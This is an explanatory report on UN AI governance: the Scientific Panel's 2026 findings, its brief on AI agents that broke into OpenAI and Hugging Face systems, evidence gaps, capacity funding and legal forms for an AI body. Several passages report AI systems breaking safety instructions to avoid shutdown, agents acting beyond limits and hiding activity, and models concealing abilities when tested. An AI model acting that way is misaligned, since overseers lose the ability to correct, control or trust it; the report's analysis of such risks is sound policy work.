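The Panel does not always keep to this position. Its July report makes two statements that most readers would take as advice. It states that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a "promising option".

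The Panel presents its findings to governments each year at the Global Dialogue, and its Co-Chairs can answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel can also issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the next Dialogue's Co-Chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations, but nothing obliges them to. The resolution provides no route for the findings to reach the Security Council.

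### The preliminary report of July 2026

The report has a chapter for each of seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, alongside a care network that could treat them |
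| Economy | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | With the help of AI, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
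| Culture, autonomy and child safety | At least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well ahead of evidence that this is safe |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Much of the concern is about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions and cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

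The benefits of AI depend on how people use it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. When later tested without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than their practice results had suggested. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

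#### How the report handles uncertainty

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it the minimum on which all 40 members agree. It therefore probably understates the risks that worry only some members, and perhaps also the benefits that only some expect.

Where the evidence conflicts, the report often gives a range. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity start at less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. Bengio described several possible futures for the technology, from a plateau to a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research, and declined to say which he expected. Unlike the IPCC's reports, this one does not give confidence levels for its main findings, so a minister who reads that weak risk management "may" lead to catastrophe cannot tell whether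 that means a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

The Panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- how AI will change the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons
- how much energy and water AI uses over its full life cycle
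- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on society.

Most of the existing studies come from rich, English-speaking countries, so even the better-supported findings may not hold elsewhere.

The short schedule left some errors in the report. The summary dates a comparison of old and new jobs to 1945, while the economics chapter dates it to 1940 and applies it only to the United States. The report describes the increase in Firefox fixes as 1,000%, but its own figures imply at least 1,300%. It also repeats the figure of 118 countries outside major discussions on AI governance, although that figure has a narrow basis. These errors don't affect the main conclusions, but they are the kind that outside reviewers catch, and the Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely in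 its later work.

### A brief on AI agents that broke into other systems

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments among its likely topics, so it changed its plans to respond. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research, according to its page.

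In the brief, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports Bengio's view that people can lose control when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, is able to pursue that goal, and runs somewhere with too few barriers to stop it. He said all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory. The Panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel worries more that today's training can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

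#### How long the process took

- May to July 2026: the agents were active. The Panel published its July report on the first day of the month in which this ended.
- Before 21 September: OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what had happened. No UN rule set a deadline for them.
- 21 September: the Panel released the brief, between 52 and 82 days after the activity ended, depending on the day in July.
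- 23 September: two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.
- 3 May 2027: the Global Dialogue meets again, 224 days after the brief.

Two months or so is fast for a committee of 40 volunteers, but if governments wait for the Dialogue, they will not take up the incident until at least 276 days after it ended. The Assembly could question the Co-Chairs sooner, but that exchange of views would not lead to a decision.

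#### Whether the Panel drew the right lesson

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief's choice of case, framing and proposed solutions, and to the Panel's lack of openness about how it works. They argue that the brief treats the breach mainly as a technical failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already has remedies.

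They have a point about openness, because the resolution lets the Panel choose its own topics without requiring it to explain the choice. The two accounts of what caused the breach are closer than the headline suggests, since the Panel also blamed poor security. They differ on how to prevent another breach. Liability would give companies a strong reason to secure their test environments, but it would do less about an agent that hides its activity, because companies can't correct activity they don't detect.

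We cannot tell from a single breach how common such agents are. These agents were in cybersecurity training and tests, where the task is often to break into systems, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that book travel or write reports. The Panel's use of wider research therefore matters more than the incident.

The brief also shows how hard it is to avoid giving advice. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. But Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Global Issues' report on the brief, presented this as a demand by the whole Panel.

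### Why the map has gaps

The Scientific Panel could draw on an independent investigation for its brief, but outsiders usually see much less. The Panel reports that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. The companies also set the limits above which they will not release a model. A General Assembly resolution could not give the Panel a right to the companies' test data.

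The newest AI systems are the hardest for outsiders to examine. Bengio pointed out that companies have internal models that nobody else can use, and that these models already write much of the code for their successors.

Even with better access, tests can mislead. If a model saw the answers during training, a high score reflects memory more than skill. The leading models all score close to 100% on older tests, so the results no longer show which is more capable. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and might hide a dangerous ability, either on a person's instructions or without them. Even a complete set of test results would then miss that ability.

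These problems get worse as a report ages. The July report used data up to May 2026, and the next annual report is due in May 2027. At the doubling rate the Panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete could grow three- to eightfold over those twelve months. Research on the effects of AI is slower still. Bengio said that labour market studies take one or two years, so a 2027 report may have to describe the effects of 2025 models.

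### Proposals for better evidence

The Panel cannot recommend policies, but its Co-Chairs can say what evidence is missing. When asked in July what would help, Ressa named access for independent evaluators, standard reporting on energy and water use, and more capacity to measure. Others have proposed creating institutions or legal duties to provide this evidence.

#### An observatory

Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory in 2023. It would keep a database of incidents, a register of the most important AI systems, and shared figures on the industry. Glenn's group later suggested an observatory for AGI. Either would collect data year-round, which the Panel could interpret.

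Part of this work already happens outside the UN. The July report takes its charts of AI progress, investment and company revenue from Epoch AI, a research group. A public observatory would make this data less dependent on one organisation and its funders. It would be most useful for tracking what outsiders can count, such as test scores, data centres and chips. It would have the same difficulty as the Panel in getting information from inside companies.

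#### Incident reports

The argument for pooling reports of AI incidents is that no single company or country sees enough of these incidents to spot every pattern, according to the Panel's page on the brief. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents.

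States have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. A definition limited to harm to outsiders would include the break-in at Hugging Face but not the agents' activity inside OpenAI, although both involved the same behaviour. Including near misses would bring earlier warnings but also many trivial reports. A reporting duty that applied only to products on the market could miss agents still in training, as OpenAI's were.

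Companies will also want to know how their incident reports will be used. Aviation investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. Copying this for AI would conflict with the stronger liability that Tucker and colleagues want, unless the law kept investigations separate from liability proceedings. Some protection for those who report seems worth having, because regulators can't investigate incidents they don't know about.

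A UN body could publish a standard form and compare the results across countries, but only national law could make companies fill it in. The voluntary exchange the Advisory Body suggested would be easier to start, but it would probably collect fewer embarrassing cases, which are often the most informative.

#### Joint tests by national institutes

Several countries have government institutes that test AI models, and these institutes have formed a network. If several of them ran the same tests on the same model, they could find out whether a result depends on the model or on the tester. They could also share the cost, and a company may find it easier to deal with one joint request than with separate requests from each institute.

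Joint tests would be particularly useful for languages that developers neglect. The July report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A tester who does not speak the language would not notice. But most countries have no such institute, and a network of the existing ones would neglect the same languages unless it brought in specialists from elsewhere.

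#### Access rights for evaluators

Evaluators need more access to a model than a chatbot interface provides. Some methods for detecting deception involve measuring the activity inside a model while it answers, and companies rarely give the access this requires. The Scientific Panel compares the situation with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

Companies have good reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access, because it could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Having evaluators work on the company's premises under security rules would address much of this concern. The countries where the companies are based, chiefly the United States and China, would still have to grant the legal right of access.

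Outsiders already have deep access to models whose weights anyone can download. But if they find something dangerous in such a model, its developer cannot take it back. Access rights are therefore most useful before release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release the model.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which, like the UN's Panel, assesses AI for governments. Governments launched the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Like the Panel, it is modelled on the IPCC, as Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* explains. It concentrates on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them. At a session on the 2026 edition, Bengio picked out the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a change since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights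 from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

In its FAQ, the UN presents the Panel as filling a gap and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That is not a fair description of the International AI Safety Report, which has come out in successive years. The better argument for having both is that the Panel also covers farming, schools, languages and children's rights, and that the General Assembly appointed its members, so a government that had no part in the Bletchley process may trust it more.

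However, the Panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap heavily on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The Panel's July report cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the lack of independent safety tests. Their agreement on these points is not a second confirmation, because they share a chair and much of their evidence, and neither has access to what companies withhold.

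The Panel and the International AI Safety Report could serve as checks on each other if the work on them were more separate. The Panel could compare the report's main claims with incident data or tests in other languages, and publish the points on which Panel members disagree. Someone other than Bengio could lead that work. At present, the Panel mostly gives a wider audience and the backing of a UN mandate to conclusions about frontier AI that were already in the report.

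## From countries' needs to a shared plan and its delivery

A capability map may show that AI reads chest X-rays well. A health minister in a poor country also needs to know whether her clinics have electricity, who would train the nurses and who would pay after the first year. Turning a country's need into a working service takes seven steps: a needs map, priorities, a plan, an assignment of tasks, money, delivery and review. UN agencies already do part of the needs mapping, and a new network of training centres could help with delivery. The steps in between are the weakest, and the fund that would pay for the work has only been proposed.

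### Measuring what a country lacks

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology dates from 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). UNESCO and a national team work through questions in five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. The questions include whether the country has a data protection law and how many people are online. The team's report makes recommendations but does not rank the country. In 2024 UNESCO said more than 50 countries were taking part, including some that had not finished their assessments. Chile was one of the first to finish, and in May 2024 its government updated its AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress.

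The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has its own AI Landscape Assessment and AI Readiness Assessment. The readiness assessment covers ethics and a government's two roles, as a user of AI and as the authority that enables others to use it. The two agencies therefore ask overlapping questions, and a small ministry may have to answer both sets.

Guterres added a rough scale in 2025. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), his report to the General Assembly (document A/79/966), he described five tiers:

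- Tier 0, "AI nascent": unreliable electricity and internet, very little expertise, and usually no national AI strategy
- Tier 1, "AI experimenters": some computing power in universities or ministries, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming
- Tier 2, "AI ready": national data centres or computing clusters, a strategy that the government is carrying out, and some start-ups
- Tier 3, "AI-enabled": wide use of AI by companies and public services
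- Tier 4, "AI developers": the countries that build large general-purpose models.

The tiers have no numerical cut-offs and the report does not sort countries into them, so a government near the border between tiers 0 and 1 could not tell from the report whether it would be among the first to get help.

#### What readiness scores miss

Governments supply many of the answers in these assessments and have reasons to slant them. A ministry may stress its weaknesses to win a grant or its strengths to attract investors.

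Honest answers can also mislead if countries are asked only whether they have a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no such strategy, and the share was 84% among the least developed countries. But many of the countries that did have one had no clear plan for carrying it out, according to the same United Nations report.

A readiness score also cannot show whether a particular system works for the people who would use it. On 22 November 2026 the Scientific Panel published its second thematic brief, on building AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get around safety protections more easily. Testing systems with questions written by native speakers costs more than a questionnaire, but it lets a ministry check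 how well a system works in the languages its users speak before buying it.

### From a list of gaps to a plan

At present each government sets its own priorities, and UN agencies help those that ask. Guterres proposed that each tier 0 country set up a national AI centre to study the needs of each sector, manage shared equipment and lead training. Internationally, the Advisory Body proposed an AI office that would publish a yearly list of investment priorities, but governments did not create the office.

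The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested another route, in which the first two Global Dialogues would produce an "AI Capacity and Access Framework". The first Dialogue ended with a general summary, so the framework would have to come out of the 2027 consultations. Even then, someone would have to rank needs across countries. No UN body has the job of deciding, for example, whether one government's request for a data centre should come before six other governments' requests for medical test data in their languages.

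According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel's brief describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting models that anyone can download, and building new ones. A country should choose among them based on the problem it wants to solve, its resources and its priorities. The Panel also found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of anything a country can invest in, yet currently attract the least investment.

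The Panel may not prescribe policy, so this finding is about as close as it can come to recommending a budget. The finding is plausible, because a ministry can use one good set of labelled X-rays to test every product it considers over several years, whereas the chips it buys today will soon be out of date.

### Sharing out the work

#### The capacity network

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres that would train officials and share expertise, computing power and data. Researchers and social entrepreneurs in countries with little computing power would get access to machines elsewhere under agreed procedures. They could also test ideas in controlled environments called "sandboxes", take online courses, or take up fellowships at universities or companies. The network would help fill the gaps that UNESCO had found in its assessments.

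A version of this network now exists. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took the first steps at the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). On 5 July 2026, 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework in Geneva, as the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports. By 23 November the network had 27 centres in five regions.

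It governs itself, and most members are universities, research centres and civil society organisations, according to *AI Capacity-Building*, a page by HIIG, the Berlin institute that joined as Germany's first member. This makes it easy to join and quick to start, but it also means that no one can instruct a centre to take on a task. A country's need for help with medical data, for example, goes unmet if none of the 27 centres wants the job.

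Short-term funding is a further weakness. Germany's development agency GIZ is paying for HIIG's part for ten months, from June 2026 to March 2027. A health ministry could not plan a five-year service around a partner with such short funding, although GIZ may extend it.

#### The data framework

The Advisory Body's data framework addresses a different obstacle, which is that hospitals and farms that have useful records may not know whether they can lawfully share them, on what terms, or with whom. The framework would promote common definitions and standards, data trusts, and regulated marketplaces for anonymised data. In a data trust, a trustee holds the data and decides who may use it, under rules agreed in advance.

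For example, ten hospitals in three countries could place X-rays in a trust. A company could test its software on them without taking copies, and the hospitals could require a fee or a lower price in return. The Advisory Body wanted the capacity network and the fund to help write model agreements and store the data. Since governments left the framework out of the Global Digital Compact, hospitals would currently have to negotiate this arrangement themselves.

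### Paying for it

In early 2025, an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched a plan for €200 billion of AI investment. But Guterres found that several such announcements did not identify the source of the money, and that many funds serve only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

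The UN already has funds that several donors pay into, such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund. The Advisory Body found that such funds have difficulty raising private money, have little AI expertise and do not always pay organisations outside the UN.

#### The proposed fund

The Advisory Body's fund would take money and donated services from public and private sources and distribute them partly through the capacity network. It would pay for shared computing, testing tools, data sets, and a library of models and data for development projects. In his 2025 report, Guterres proposed a narrower purpose for the fund, which would concentrate on tier 0 countries, with some help for tier 1. It would give each country a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning basic skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and a part in international cooperation.

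A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess projects. The fund would close once it reached its goals.

Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Split equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, this would be about $11 million to $33 million each. A smaller group would get more per country, but the report does not specify the group's size.

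#### Ways to raise and pay out the money

| Option | How it would work | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction contributions | Technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions | Airline ticket charge for the health agency Unitaid, over $2.5 billion since 2006 | Companies can stop at any time |
| Digital asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small share of transactions | None given | Income would rise and fall with the market |
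| Co-financing | Development banks add loans to the fund's grants | Already in use | Poor countries have to repay the loans |
| AI development bonds | Donors make binding long-term pledges, and investors lend against them | Vaccine bonds, which nearly doubled Gavi's funding over five years | Brings money forward but adds little to the total |
| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels debt, and the country invests the same amount in AI | None given | The country still has to find the money |
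| Performance-based grants | The fund pays as a country reaches agreed targets | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, over $65 billion since 2002 | The weakest countries may miss their targets |
| Support for local companies | Grants cover part of the risk for private investors | A scheme of the World Food Programme and the UN Capital Development Fund | Works only once a country has basic capacity |

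Even if the transaction contribution were set at its highest rate, 0.05%, platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. The airline precedent, Unitaid's charge, has raised only roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace $3 billion would take about 23 years. Countries such as France also make passengers pay that charge as a tax, whereas technology companies would contribute voluntarily.

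Bonds are more promising for large projects because donors cannot easily withdraw. The vaccine bonds are backed by legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. But a data centre needs new equipment long before 20 years have passed, so donors could still be paying for machines that nobody uses.

#### Coordinating other funders

Guterres also proposed a platform where funders would meet every quarter, share their plans, look for gaps and agree on common ways to measure results. The platform would not distribute money, and each funder would keep control of its own. It would be cheap and could begin without the fund. It could prevent two donors from paying for the same training course, but it could not make donors fill the gaps it found.

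A matching service would do something similar for donated computing time, data and training. Companies would offer services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent. Recipients would have to request the help, which gives them some protection against unwanted gifts. They would still need to check what a service costs once the free period ends and how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

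### What became of the 2026 proposals

The $3 billion that Guterres called for in February 2026 was the top of the earlier range. He described it as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. This is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

On 1 July, Guterres promised to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He was more specific in Shanghai on 17 July, announcing forthcoming recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

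There is no clear public sign that the Secretary-General has presented recommendations for the fund. On 23 November he spoke in Barbados at a summit meant to narrow the gap between AI's risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, EconoTimes' account of the speech, still describes the fund as his proposal and mentions no published recommendations or pledges. The network, by contrast, had grown from 19 signatories to 27 centres, which suggests that governments find it easier to nominate a university than to commit money.

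Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says his departure comes at a critical moment for AI governance. His successor could take up the fund, change it or drop it.

### Checking delivery

UN agencies, governments and development banks currently deliver AI projects separately and mostly review their own work. The 2025 report proposed independent evaluations and a yearly public report on changes in countries' AI capacity and the effects on development. Contributions to the fund and the fund's decisions would also be public, but its financial reports would show only total spending. An outsider could see that the fund had approved a clinic project, for example, but might not be able to find out how much the project cost.

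The choice of measure matters as much as who does the measuring. As evidence that training works, the United Nations report cites a GIZ course for officials in which over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because no single official implements a national strategy, several graduates may be counting the same strategy, and there is no comparison with countries that sent nobody.

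The UN's tracking of its own promises has a similar problem. *Objective 5.9*, the UN page that follows up the Global Digital Compact's request for financing options, lists one milestone, the submission of Guterres's report, and marks it "Completed". That is accurate, since governments had asked only for a report, but no country has more computing power or trained staff as a result.

### An example: reading X-rays in public clinics

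A hypothetical low-income country of 15 million people has 300 public clinics and very few radiologists. Its health ministry wants software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The World Health Organization has recommended such software since 2021 for screening people aged 15 and over.

A national readiness assessment shows that the country has weak electricity supplies and no AI strategy. The ministry cannot decide where to begin from this alone, so it surveys the clinics. It finds that 120 have reliable power and internet, and that 40 of these also have digital X-ray machines. The ministry puts tuberculosis screening ahead of a medical chatbot because nurses can act on the result with medicines they already have. It plans to start in the 40 clinics, with 40 X-rays a week in each, or 80,000 in total over a working year of 50 weeks.

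The ministry then assigns the tasks. It will run the service itself and buy the software through a tender. A university in the capacity network agrees to test the product with local radiologists before the clinics use it.

In the test on 5,000 local X-rays, the software detects only 75% of cases, compared with the 90% its supplier advertises, because many patients have lungs damaged by mining dust. If 1,600 of the 80,000 people have tuberculosis, the software would miss 400 of them instead of 160. A more sensitive setting raises detection to 90% but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. With that setting, the clinics will find 1,440 patients and flag 7,840 people who do not have the disease. All 9,280 will need a laboratory test, and about one in six will have tuberculosis.

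| Illustrative cost | One-off | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic survey and plan | $150,000 | – |
| Local test, repeated after software updates | $250,000 | $40,000 |
| Back-up power, internet and computers | $600,000 | $160,000 |
| Link to patient records, with data protection | $300,000 | – |
| Staff training | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Software, at $1 per X-ray | – | $80,000 |
| Support team of six | – | $120,000 |
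| 9,280 laboratory tests at $15 | – | $139,200 |
| Treatment of 1,440 patients at $150 | – | $216,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,500,000** | **$805,200** |

Over five years the service costs about $5.5 million, of which the software accounts for only 7%. The clinics would have found and treated some of these patients anyway, so the extra cost is a little lower. If a donor pays for the set-up and the first three years, it spends $3.9 million, and the ministry must then find over $800,000 a year. Many pilot projects would end at this point, so the plan should state from the start who pays in year four.

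In this example, one service in 40 of 300 clinics would use half of an $11 million national share of the proposed fund. It might be better for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to pay for the laboratory tests and treatment, since it already supports that kind of work. The AI fund could pay for the power, the data protection and the local test set, which later projects could also use.

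After a year, the ministry reports that all 40 clinics are connected and every nurse has completed the training. But laboratory results take three weeks and half of the patients never come back for them, so 720 of the 1,440 people the software correctly flagged go untreated. Reviewers would miss this failure if they counted only connected clinics and training certificates.

### Objections to a UN plan for AI capacity

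#### Donors will choose the projects

Voluntary donors usually have preferences about how their money is spent. HIIG's programme, for instance, is meant to help civil society groups in sub-Saharan Africa take part in making AI law. That may be useful, but a German institute with German money chose the theme and the region, and a health ministry there might have asked for something else.

Guterres's design includes some protection against donor control. Recipients would sit on the steering committee and independent experts would assess proposals. He also suggested borrowing from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, where committees in each country design the programmes. This would stop a donor from imposing its own project, but the donor could still give only to countries or subjects it likes unless the fund refused money with such conditions. A new fund with no pledges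 would find that hard. It could at least publish the requests it had turned down for lack of money, to show which needs donors avoid.

#### Shared computing will help those who need it least

A university with good engineers can use donated computing time immediately, unlike a ministry with power cuts and no data specialists. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a similar point in a UN announcement: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

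The Advisory Body found that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. Yet it warned against promising everyone access to advanced computing and wrote that the answer "may not always be more compute". Guterres's report suggests a small amount of local computing for the poorest countries, with rented machines for the rest. The Panel adds that countries can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data.

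These replies answer the objection only if the fund spends its money accordingly. Technology companies can donate computing time more easily than anything else, so a fund short of cash might mostly hand out computing time. In the clinic example, computing power is a small part of the cost, and free access to a supercomputer would have solved none of the ministry's problems. A fund for tier 0 countries should probably pay for people, data and electricity first.

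#### Plans create no duty to deliver

A plan agreed at the Global Dialogue would not be binding, so governments could endorse it without contributing anything, and agencies could carry on with their existing projects.

Defenders of the fund can reply that contracts can create the duty even if the plan does not. Under a performance-based grant, a ministry gets the next payment only after it reaches an agreed target, such as a number of patients treated. Under a bond, donors are legally bound to pay what they have pledged. Vaccine programmes have used such bonds, and the Global Fund has used such grants for over two decades, without any UN body having power over governments.

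This holds recipients to their promises better than it holds donors to theirs, since no contract exists until a donor chooses to sign one. Strict targets can also punish the countries with the least capacity. If the clinics in the example missed their target because of power cuts, withholding the next payment would leave the ministry with even less money for generators. The fund could deal with this by paying for basic equipment in advance and tying only later payments to results.

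## How such a body could be created, governed and paid for

A contract can bind a ministry or a donor to a single project. Whether an AI body could ask more of governments depends on its legal form. It could be an office in the UN Secretariat, a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, a specialised agency, a treaty organisation with its own link to the UN, or an organisation outside the UN.

Governments can create some of these forms quickly, but those have little power over states. The forms with more power need the consent of the states they would constrain, which is not easy to get. The Inquirer reported that a US representative who objected to how the UN chose the Scientific Panel said her government "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence.

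### Five legal forms

| Form | What creates it | Votes or ratifications | How long a comparable body took | Power to bind states | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | The Secretary-General's decision, with posts in the UN budget | Two thirds of the Assembly for the budget | ODET: about three months | None | A reorganisation or a budget cut |
| Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | A resolution (Article 22 of the Charter) | Simple majority, but two thirds for the budget | Scientific Panel: nearly 17 months from the Compact to the appointment of members | None | A new resolution or a budget cut |
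| Specialised agency | A treaty, then an agreement with the UN (Articles 57 and 63) | As the treaty requires; 26 ratifications for ICAO | ICAO: 28 months from signature | Members only, as far as the treaty allows | Members leave or stop paying |
| Treaty organisation with its own UN link | A treaty, then a separate agreement with the UN | 18 ratifications for the IAEA, 65 for the chemical weapons treaty | IAEA: three years and seven months from the first proposal; chemical weapons organisation: four years and three months from signature | Members only, sometimes with inspections | Members leave or stop paying |
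| Organisation outside the UN | Whatever its founders agree | The founders' consent | Wassenaar export control group: two years after its predecessor closed | Only if the founders sign a binding agreement | The founders leave or block decisions |

#### An office in the Secretariat

The Secretary-General appoints the UN's staff under rules that the General Assembly makes. He can therefore rearrange existing offices himself, but he needs the Assembly's approval for new posts in the regular budget. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) opened in January 2025, little more than three months after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. The UN could open it quickly because it built on the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

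The AI office that the Advisory Body wanted could start the same way, though it could not give orders to agencies or governments. The next Secretary-General could also easily undo it, for example by merging it with another office. Mergers are already under way under the UN80 reform.

#### A subsidiary organ of the General Assembly

Article 22 of the United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to create the subsidiary organs it considers necessary. The resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue does not cite the article, but it establishes both "within the United Nations", as Article 22 permits. Such bodies can be large, as with UNDP, which the Assembly also created and which has its own governing board and offices around the world.

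The Assembly normally needs only a simple majority, although it can decide, also by simple majority, that a further category of questions needs two thirds. Neither threshold looks like much of an obstacle, since the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, far more than two thirds of the votes cast. Funding is the harder problem, because one of the two opponents, the United States, pays 22% of the regular budget.

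The Assembly can close a subsidiary organ as easily as it created it. It could close the Panel and the Dialogue during the review of the Compact that begins in 2027, so the Panel could end before its first members complete their three-year terms in February 2029. The resolution does not specify what happens if governments discuss the matter and fail to agree.

#### A specialised agency

Under Article 57, governments create a specialised agency by agreement among themselves, and it must have "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social or related fields. The UN cannot set one up alone, but it can start the negotiations under Article 59, and the Economic and Social Council can prepare a draft treaty. Governments must then ratify the treaty, and under Article 63 the Assembly must approve the agency's agreement with the UN.

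This effort can make the rules easier to update. The World Health Organization's health regulations, which the World Internet Conference programme cites as a model, bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. An AI agency with the same power could revise its safety standards without a new treaty each time. Governments would consent once to the procedure, and later revisions would then bind every member that did not object. However, a government that expects to dislike the standards can refuse to join.

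The General Assembly may examine an agency's administrative budget but can only make recommendations about it, so the agency is well protected from the Assembly. The agency's own members are a greater risk, because they can leave and stop paying dues.

#### A treaty organisation with its own link to the UN

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) each have a founding treaty and a separate agreement with the UN, but they are not specialised agencies. Their work concerns security, which doesn't fit well within the economic and social fields listed in Article 57 of the UN Charter. An AI body with inspectors would probably need the same legal form.

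US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The chemical weapons treaty that created the OPCW opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The OPCW took longer to create than these dates suggest, because governments had already negotiated the treaty for more than a decade.

Members of the OPCW must destroy their chemical weapons and cannot refuse a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit requested by another member. Enforcement is weaker. Wasil and colleagues recount that the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons and obstructing investigations, but this left the case largely unresolved.

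A treaty does not always produce a strong body. The Biological Weapons Convention took three years to enter into force, and it has no inspectors. Its support unit, set up in 2006, has three full-time staff.

Which states must ratify a treaty matters more than how many. The IAEA's statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency would therefore start with several of the most important countries, but no single one could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all 44 states it names. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

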